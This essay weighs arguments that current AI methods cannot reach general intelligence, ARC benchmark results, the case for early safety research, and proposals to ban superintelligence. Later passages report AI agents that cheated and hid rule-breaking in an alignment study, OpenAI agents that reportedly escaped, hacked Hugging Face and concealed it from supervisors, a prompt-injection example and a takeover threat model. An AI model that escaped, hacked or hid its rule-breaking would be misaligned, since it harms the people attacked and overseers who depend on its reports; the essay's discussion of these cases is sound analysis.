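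LeCun's figures also suggest a simpler limit, the supply of text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the good public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. That is a serious obstacle to scaled pre-training, but less of one to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces new training material each time it attempts a task.

### Models that stop learning

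Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. He is more concerned with when models learn than with what they learn from. Once a developer releases a model, the numbers in its network normally stay fixed. The model can use what someone tells it during a task, but a year of work for one company leaves its network unchanged.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two, who founded the company Oak Lab together, defend a "big world hypothesis". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. If so, a fixed model, however large, will fall behind in any job that keeps changing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, recorded in 2025, the host restates the view more strongly, saying that no amount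 of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture, which will make today's approach obsolete once it exists.

It is hard to let a network keep learning because training it on new material can overwrite the numbers that encode what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that it remains able to learn. If he is right, researchers already have good ideas for building the missing component, and his argument is a reason to expect a large improvement in AI, possibly soon.

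Developers also have partial substitutes, such as giving agents files for notes and replacing models often. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, two more OpenAI versions in September and GPT-6.2 in November. A new version can be trained on recent science, but it won't normally include what one agent learned about one client. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest for work that depends on long experience with particular people and projects.

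Sutton also claims that ordinary generative AI cannot make scientific discoveries. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* gives his reasoning. A system that learns only to imitate examples usually owes its good output to those examples. When it goes beyond them, it cannot evaluate what it produces, and on factual questions people call the result hallucination. To discover something, a system must also test its new ideas and build on the ones that work. Search and reinforcement learning can provide that step, but imitation alone doesn't.

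The models behind the mathematical results of 2026 used reinforcement learning and proof checkers, so those results don't refute Sutton's claim about pure imitation. They do refute the argument, based on his claim, that current AI systems can't discover anything. His objection still applies in fields without a checker.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

*PotARCin* (2026) sets out Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires a new skill from limited experience. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to traveling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. On this view, a model that passes every law exam may have many skills without being able to learn new ones efficiently.

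Chollet also built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test his claim. In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The second version requires combining several ideas in an unfamiliar way. The third, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win.

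In the third version, a system also has to learn quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the square of the system's efficiency compared with a human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the baseline.

The first early score in the table below comes from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes, the second from The Decoder and the third from R&D World. The latest scores are for GPT-6.2 and come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

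| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (GPT-4.5, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (every leading model at launch) | 100% |

Chollet was right about pre-training. Larger models took four years to get from 0 to 5 percent on the first test. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent by using a lot of computation at run time, and Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the breakthrough to a shift from massive pre-training to run-time computation. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still maintained that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". Even if pre-training has plateaued, known techniques can continue to advance, because run-time reasoning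 is one of them.

On the third test, ARC Prize wrongly predicted that AI would need more actions than people even when it finished a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its better setup, used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had failed and called the result meaningful progress. Anyone who still says that current AI cannot learn an unfamiliar task efficiently now needs to point to a different kind of task as evidence.

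The same experiment bears on Sutton's worry about memory. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 percent. OpenAI's own software raised this to 99.9 percent by preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. The software supplied the memory without any change to the network. However, Astra only had to remember what happened during a game, which is much easier than remembering what happened over years in a job.

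These scores are limited as evidence. OpenAI's listed score on the third test rose from under 8 percent in July to over 99 percent in September, and developers can train on similar games even if they never see the hidden ones. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work, and ARC Prize says a perfect score does not prove AGI. *PotARCin* questions what even the first test measures, since a model may produce the right grid without learning a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

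Smaller models' results are another warning. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on the first test and 81.7 percent on the second, but only 2.55 percent on the third. Its first two scores alone would have suggested that it was good at handling novelty. The leading models could fail in the same way on the next kind of novelty they are tested on.

### A learning algorithm nobody has found

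Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects the decisive advance to come from outside this line of work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he offers the human brain as proof that such a core exists.

Byrnes starts from the genome, which has to contain the brain's design. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and it also describes the rest of the body. That leaves little room for detailed knowledge of the world, so the brain must learn most of it. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times. Human brains have also had little time to evolve since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same unmodified brain design invented farming, science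 and computers, none of which it evolved to do. Byrnes concludes that a fairly compact algorithm can learn to do everything people do, and that neuroscientists don't yet know how it works.

He guesses that a machine using such an algorithm could start from nothing and reach human level on about one gaming graphics chip. That would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He roughly estimates that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

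The brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity, while Astra's best run through the hidden games cost about $19,000. (The second figure is a price that covers more than energy, so the gap in energy use is smaller.) But the brain doesn't show how soon anyone will find the algorithm, or that ordinary chips could run it on as little power as neurons do. It also doesn't rule out language models reaching the same abilities less efficiently. Byrnes says he believes they never will, "not soon, not ever", but doesn't defend this belief in the essay.

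To explain how a simple insight could stay hidden when the rewards for finding it are so large, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which then had a million-dollar prize and no solution. A language model has since helped prove it. The comparison still shows that a valuable answer can stay hidden for a long time. But Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way earlier research software would, and the proof makes that much harder to believe.

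### Which of the four cases the arguments support

The four arguments are often quoted together, as if they supported a single conclusion, but they point to different cases.

| Source of doubt | What is missing | Case it supports |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of the physical world | Second, if developers can add one to present systems; third, if a small model of a new kind is enough |
| Sutton | Learning that continues after training | Second, if it is an added component; third, if Oak Lab reaches its goal of a mind that runs on 20 watts |
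| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Second, when he first made the argument; recent scores on his tests favor the first |
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | Third |
| AAAI survey | Not specified | Any except the version of the first that relies on scaling alone |

None of the four researchers argues convincingly that strong general AI is out of reach for decades. LeCun and Sutton are trying to build what they think is missing, and only the later part of Byrnes's range extends toward mid-century. To support the fourth case, someone would have to show that the new methods will also fail, or that researchers will take decades to find them.

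Sarma and colleagues describe an argument that current systems can't reach AGI and also can't invent the methods that would, because inventing them takes creative leaps that these systems don't reliably make. If so, people would have to find every breakthrough themselves, no faster than before. The psychologist Gary Marcus goes further in one respect by doubting that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, can reach general intelligence at all. AI's mathematical discoveries are some evidence against the claim about creative leaps.

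### Predictions that could settle the dispute

A skeptical claim is of little use if no result could count against it. 杨 mentions a paper in which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Unless someone names a leap in advance, a defender of this view can decide after any discovery that it didn't require one. Sutton's estimate that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence is also hard to test, because nobody knows how to measure the rest. LeCun's "never" applies to training on text alone, and developers no longer build leading systems that way, so the performance of those systems can neither confirm nor refute it.

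Other claims do make predictions, but people keep repeating them after results have contradicted them. For example, the claim that AI fails at ARC needs a date and a version number, because it was true of the third version in March 2026 but false by September. ARC Prize handled this well by stating its prediction, testing it, and publishing the result that proved it wrong.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), by an attorney in New Delhi, also tries to make skepticism testable. It proposes 23 separate constraints on general intelligence, drawn from law, economics and anthropology as well as computing, and argues that neither scaling nor any single new architecture can satisfy them all. It makes five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a condition that would refute it. Byrnes makes a simpler prediction, that a language model will never found a company and bring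 it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. This prediction has no deadline, but one success would refute it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone would not show which side is right. If larger models can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about cause and effect, and carry out long projects with many steps, the case that known techniques suffice becomes much stronger. If they stay brittle despite the extra computation, something is probably missing from the design. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence of progress on unfamiliar problems, at least in small, closed worlds, but they provide no evidence about projects that last for months.

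Some useful tests are due within a year. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If systems built on language models do both, LeCun will lose much of his best evidence. If only systems built on something like JEPA succeed, he will have been right about physical skill, but it will still be unclear how much intellectual work depends on that skill.

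## Whether doubt about feasibility weakens the case for safety research

People who think known techniques lack something essential often conclude that safety research can wait, because strong general AI doesn't exist yet and will work differently from today's systems. They add that later researchers will know how it works and will have better tools, so a dollar spent then should buy more safety than a dollar spent now.

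The AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng adds that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

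Ng thought that human-level AI needed very different algorithms because translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. The gap in quality no longer supports his view, since even LeCun now grants that language models translate better than people. But people still learn a language from much less text, so that part of his evidence still holds.

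The economist Robin Hanson gives a more developed version of this argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that we will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now have other uses, so spending them now requires a compelling reason. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with people in 1500, who he says could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organizations and weapons.

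In 2017, Hanson allowed an exception for the scenario known as "foom", in which a small team's AI improves so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Laws, competitors and social norms normally keep organizations in check, and Hanson expects them to do the same for organizations that run AI. They could not restrain a system that became so powerful so quickly, so its first design would have to be safe. Hanson thinks foom is unlikely and concludes that early safety work is worth much less to society than its supporters believe, although any company should take care to control its own systems.

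### Whether researchers have anything to study

Some safety research addresses faults in present systems. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page obeys it. A company that uses such agents wants a remedy whether or not AGI is ever built, so doubts about feasibility do not reduce the value of this work.

A skeptic can accept that and still hold that research aimed at strong general AI has nothing to work on. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the part of safety research that tries to make AI do what people intend), answered this narrower claim in 2016. Nobody knew which method would lead to strong general AI, so he proposed concentrating on the case in which existing methods would be enough. He called the result "prosaic" AGI and gave it a chance of more than 10 percent. In that case, researchers already have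 the methods they need to study. Christiano also thought that the proposals for aligning such a system depended little on the unresolved details, so waiting would let researchers work somewhat faster but give them no fundamental insight. After the results of 2026, a figure below 10 percent would be hard to defend.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the design. Suppose that every possible design needs completely different safety work, and that the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who bet on that design do useful work with probability p, so knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25 percent, an hour of research would be at most four times as valuable, and less than that if the designs have problems in common. Hanson is right that waiting makes research more efficient, and better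 tools could add to the gain. But his argument works only if the gain is large, and Christiano's limit shows that learning the design can't produce a large gain unless there are very many possible designs with almost nothing in common.

Timing matters too. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is about ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. A skeptic who gives early arrival only a 20 percent chance can put that guess into a sum:

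$$\frac{0.2 \times 10}{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.71$$

About 71 percent of the value of an hour's work then comes from early arrival, which the skeptic considers unlikely. For someone who gives early arrival a 2 percent chance, the share is 17 percent. The factor of ten is a guess, but the calculation shows why a moderate skeptic should not plan as if late arrival were certain. Known techniques are also most likely to be the ones that matter if arrival is early.

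### How much of the research would transfer

If another method wins, some of this work will be wasted. The amount depends on what the researchers studied.

| Research | What it depends on | What would survive a change of method |
|---|---|---|
| Training remedies for known failures | A network that developers can retrain with examples or rewards | The list of failures and many of the tests; few of the remedies |
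| Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network | The structure of that network | General ideas; researchers would have to rebuild the tools |
| Evaluation of behavior | A system that testers can give tasks to | Most tests, unless the system keeps changing after the test |
| Monitoring and containment | The computers, accounts and permissions that the system uses | Most of it, unless the system is capable enough to defeat it |
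| Theory of goals and decisions | Assumptions about how the system chooses | All of it, if the assumptions fit the new system |

In the second of the four cases, developers add a component to present methods, so most of this research should transfer, though the component could undermine some of it. If developers add learning that continues after release, as Sutton recommends, a test before release no longer describes the system that people use a year later. Byrnes makes this point in *Foom & Doom 1* about brain-like AI, which might work out after a test something it didn't understand during it. Evaluators would have to test such a system repeatedly, which they can start learning to do now.

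The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, chose theoretical research because its results could carry over to different AI systems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) focused on problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They wanted a theoretical foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but engineers now knew what a practical program had to approximate.

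One problem Soares and Fallenstein describe is how to design an agent that accepts being switched off. An agent that values shutdown less than finishing its task has a reason to block the off button, and one that values shutdown more has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the agent's values so that it is exactly indifferent between the two. Soares and Fallenstein consider this only a partial solution, since an indifferent agent, for instance, has no reason to keep the button working. The problem is not specific to neural networks, so a solution would be useful for any system that weighs outcomes in this way.

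However, Soares and Fallenstein concede a good deal to Ng. They accept that most of the work of aligning a real system is "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs. They also admit that their theory might help people build intelligent systems in general, which is one reason some critics think safety research can do harm. They defend early work because, although it may turn out to be irrelevant, they think making no preparations is a much larger risk.

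Ten years later, MIRI (2024) judged that the field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what was needed, and moved its main effort to policy and communications. It now hopes for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI made this change because it expected such AI to arrive too soon for the research to succeed, not because it doubted that such AI was feasible.

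That is some evidence against theory as a way to prepare, but only weak evidence that theory cannot work. In a comment on the announcement, one reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader added that conceptual progress is often hard to see until it produces a result, as with relativity. A funder can fairly conclude that theory transfers well but that nobody can predict when it will produce results.

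### Starting when the warning comes

Even if research today is inefficient, waiting may leave too little time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far off the problem is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

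The asteroid analogy supports Russell's claim about time but does not address Ng's main complaint. Astronomers can measure an asteroid and calculate its path, so engineers know what they have to deflect, whereas Ng said he did not know how to work productively on AI that might be centuries away. Russell's other reply addresses that complaint more directly. People are not yet trying to move billions of humans to Mars, but companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. Russell therefore compares AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

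Russell's case for safety research did not depend on AI arriving soon. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed researchers in 2016, and 67.5 percent of them thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell had given that answer himself, and that the same reasoning would imply that nobody should worry about climate change.

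A simple sum makes the point about time exact. Let S be the number of years the research needs when each step has to wait for the result of the one before, and let W be the number of years between a clear warning and the arrival of strong general AI. If AI arrives in year T, the warning comes in year T − W. Researchers who start then finish in year T − W + S, so they are late by

$$(T - W + S) - T = S - W$$

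If safety research takes 10 years and researchers wait to start until a warning comes 4 years before strong general AI arrives, they will finish 6 years too late, whether it arrives in 2035 or 2085.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's view that early work is useful mainly if change is sudden. Four years of visible, gradual progress would not be sudden, yet researchers who waited for a sudden change would still miss the deadline. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* was one of several replies that disputed his claim. Hanson can answer that being late would do limited harm, because courts, competitors and customers would keep imperfect systems in check while researchers caught up. The disagreement then depends on the untested question of whether those institutions can handle AI that is as capable as the people who run them.

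By this calculation, skeptics have one good argument for delay. Someone who is sure that strong general AI will not arrive before 2060 can ignore warnings, start a 10-year program in 2050 and lose nothing. In the fourth case, where no method succeeds for decades, it is therefore reasonable to delay research that is needed only for strong general AI. But that plan depends on knowing the date, and forecasts are unstable. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 less than three months after leaving it almost unchanged.

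Warnings can also fail because people don't believe them. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Dafoe and Russell recount that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The first atomic bomb was still twelve years away, but only physicists who took Szilard's idea seriously could use that time to prepare. W therefore has to start when funders and researchers believe the warning.

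### What follows if a cheap new method is coming

Byrnes, like LeCun, doubts that language models will reach strong general AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion about safety research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that his brain-like method will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run of a few weeks. If W is between 0 and 2 years, a 10-year research program that starts only when the warning comes will finish 8 to 10 years late. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to solve alignment and work out how to test such systems safely while the new method is still obscure.

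He also thinks most people who work on AI safety and governance are preparing for the wrong thing. He estimates that more than 95 percent of them expect a continuous path from language models to superintelligence. A new learning algorithm would make many of their remedies useless, and he expects it to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models. He answers Ng's question about what to study by proposing the human brain, which can be examined today.

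So doubt about language models can lower the value of safety research on them and raise the value of other safety research. Anyone who argues that safety research is premature because language models won't lead to strong general AI has to rule out the possibility that Byrnes describes.

Byrnes's timetable is the weak point. He admits that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. He expects one here because he sees nothing that would hold a brain-like system back between its first impressive result and superintelligence. But engineers often discover such obstacles only when they build something. Neuroscientists have also searched for the brain's algorithm for decades, so someone who shares his view of language models might reasonably expect the search to take many more years. Still, a funder doesn't need to accept the two-year figure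 to support some research on alternatives to language models. If there is even a moderate chance of such a method, a field that puts nearly all its effort into one design is badly diversified.

### Whether AI can do the research in time

The most hopeful objection to the lead-time sum is that AI will speed up safety research once the warning comes. If it makes each step k times as fast, researchers who wait for the warning are late by S/k − W. For research that would otherwise take 10 years, the results are:

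| Warning | No speedup | 2.5 times as fast | 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years late | On time | 2 years early |
| 2 years | 8 years late | 2 years late | On time |
| None | 10 years late | 4 years late | 2 years late |

The best evidence that AI can do such work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten common failures in small open models, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again.

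The score for each test is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so doing well on only one was not enough. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

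The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero.

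That comparison favors the agents. They could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the people had one attempt and could not see results. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. With agents at about $4 an hour and researchers at $150, even a modest success rate would make this arrangement worthwhile.

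The experiment also showed that remedies for language models can transfer to larger language models, which is what matters in the first case. In a further trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than the small models. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model close to the released version's scores on the ten failures. The study provides no evidence about a new kind of AI. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs because agents cheated, including some in which an agent concealed that it had broken a rule.

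Unlike the ten failures, much of alignment research has no tests, so someone has to judge which problems matter and whether a proposal addresses them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another experienced researcher and 50 percent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4 percent of the time, so even the model's small lead over chance is uncertain.

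A deeper difficulty is that Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers, who may themselves be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI sabotages it, because many alignment tasks are vague and hard to check. People and AI systems may overlook the same mistakes, and developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. Byrnes has a similar worry, because people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw part of this in 2014, when they chose problems they thought people could not safely delegate to machines.

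If AI speeds up only the checkable work, the rest sets the pace. Suppose that 5 of the 10 years are checkable work and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The total is then

$$\frac{5}{10} + 5 = 5.5 \text{ years}$$

With a four-year warning, researchers who waited would still be a year and a half late. They would do better to begin with the uncheckable half, which AI is least able to take over and which includes much of the theory that transfers best. The equal split is only an illustration, but beginning with the uncheckable part is better for any split in which that part takes longer than the warning.

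Funders can also try to lengthen the warning by paying for better evaluation. Testers would then notice the signs of approaching strong general AI sooner, so W would grow even if no system became safer. Evaluation also transfers to new methods better than most remedies do, so it is a sensible choice for a funder who doubts that today's techniques will lead to strong general AI.

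## Whether to ban a technology before anyone knows how to build it

Doubts about feasibility are also an argument against a ban. In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence. LeCun objected that banning superintelligence before there was a working design was like banning jet engines in 1920. Rob Bensinger of MIRI then asked what observation would change LeCun's mind.

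LeCun's comparison suggests that governments might wait for a working design before imposing a ban. Whether they can safely wait depends on what people would lose from an early ban, how long a later one would take to put in place, and whether people could recover from the first failure.

### What the jet engine comparison gets right

In 1920 nobody had a working jet engine. Frank Whittle applied for a patent in 1930 and had an engine running in 1937, and a German jet aircraft flew in 1939. A legislator in 1920 could not have written a sensible safety rule about turbine blades, because nobody knew how hot they would get or which metal could withstand the heat. LeCun's objection would be strong if Miotti were proposing a safety standard for superintelligence.

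Legislators can forbid a result long before anyone knows how to achieve it. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The rule set a speed and did not mention engines, so it also applied to aircraft that nobody had designed yet. Britain's limit on embryo research is a closer precedent, and it came up in a House of Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*). In 1984 a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists could not get close to 14 days until 2016.

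Both rules are workable because anyone can measure a speed or count days. Nobody has a comparable measure of intelligence, so the jet engine comparison is more useful as a warning about definitions than as proof that an early ban is absurd. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, cites other precedents: the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those treaties all dealt with things that already existed, and the speaker warns against concluding that a superintelligence treaty would be normal.

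### The cost of banning too early or too late

An early ban does little harm if it is narrow and the technology is out of reach. Suppose LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. A law that forbade only superintelligence would then leave every language-model company free to carry on, because none of them could build it. It would mainly constrain people looking for a better approach, as LeCun's company is. A ban does more harm when it also forbids ordinary work that might lead to superintelligence, and legislators who don't know which work leads there have a reason to forbid a lot of it.

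If known techniques are enough, even a narrow ban would deprive people of whatever medicines, discoveries and income safe systems could have produced. Bans can also remain in force after the conditions that justified them have changed. The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was more than 50 years old when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025, and it applied equally to loud aircraft and the quieter ones that engineers later designed.

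Waiting is risky because treaties are slow. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in 1987. If a treaty on strong general AI also takes 13 years, and governments wait for a warning that comes 4 years before the AI is built, the treaty will come 9 years after the AI. A single country can pass a law much faster, but that law does not bind other countries.

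Miotti also argues for acting early because, within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips could shrink the equipment needed for training so much that monitoring becomes impossible. Today, training the most capable systems takes advanced chips, nearly all made by one Taiwanese company, and data centers that use as much power as a small city. Inspectors can trace the chips, and the data centers are visible from space.

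That argument is persuasive if superintelligence needs a lot of computation now and will need less later, but weaker if the missing method needs little computation from the start. A treaty based on monitoring data centers would miss such a method whether governments signed it this year or in 2035. To stop the method, governments would have to restrict research itself, as MIRI's draft agreement does, which is much more intrusive than monitoring data centers.

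Governments that wait for a working design may also fail to notice when one exists. Whittle had to understand an engine fairly well before building it, but developers of language models train a network and then find out what it can do. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what goes on inside these networks. A company could have a working design for months before anyone there recognized it. A useful answer to Bensinger would therefore name something people could observe before the system is finished, such as a language model carrying out a year-long project without help.

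### If the first failure cannot be undone

Aviation is a poor guide to AI failures that could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from them. Much of the safety of modern flying comes from studying crashes. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently. Des Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, argues in a commentary for the defense think tank RUSI that humanity would not get a second chance to avoid extinction by uncontrollable AI.

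If Browne is right, even a small chance of disaster matters. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that superintelligence arrives while governments wait, and a 10 percent chance that it would then kill everyone, should put the extinction risk of waiting at 0.5 percent. Few people would knowingly accept that risk for a few more years of research. But when everyone could die, this reasoning lets almost any invented probability justify almost any precaution, so the two percentages need evidence behind them.

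Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident caused nothing like the permanent harm that Browne fears, which is some evidence that people can recover from failures of present systems. But OpenAI is badly placed to contain a more capable system if it needs nearly two weeks to notice a breach.

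### Why forecasts do not settle the policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI by rewarding success, and that this does not give it the goals they intended. They compare the process to evolution, which favored ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They expect that a system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would take the resources it needed and prevent anyone from interfering. Its developers would die as a result, so they could not learn from the mistake.

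*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, which applies if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think something like those techniques could succeed, which makes a ban urgent for them. The OpenAI incident gives some support to their claim about goals, since nobody wanted the agents to hack a company. It is much weaker evidence on whether a system could overpower everyone, or whether developers would fail to notice and correct bad goals in a series of weaker systems first. People who expect gradual progress usually reject the argument at that last step.

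Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on their book's website, that a ban is in every country's interest and that any government that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. This is a poor example for their purpose because it shows that fear can stop a government from using a weapon it has already built, whereas a superintelligence treaty has to stop governments from building superintelligence at all.

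Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who used to work at MIRI, is much less sure that AGI is close. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he challenged people who are confident that it will arrive within a few years, yet he still takes a ban seriously. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks AGI will arrive within 50 years, with every year equally likely, still gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving in the next ten. Longer timelines also make a ban more practical, because a treaty that takes 13 years would be too late if AGI arrives in 2028 but may be in time if it arrives in 2045.

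Gary Marcus has doubts about current methods too, but he reaches a different conclusion in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants a federal AI agency. But he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would prefer conditional permission, and borrows his wording for it from the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

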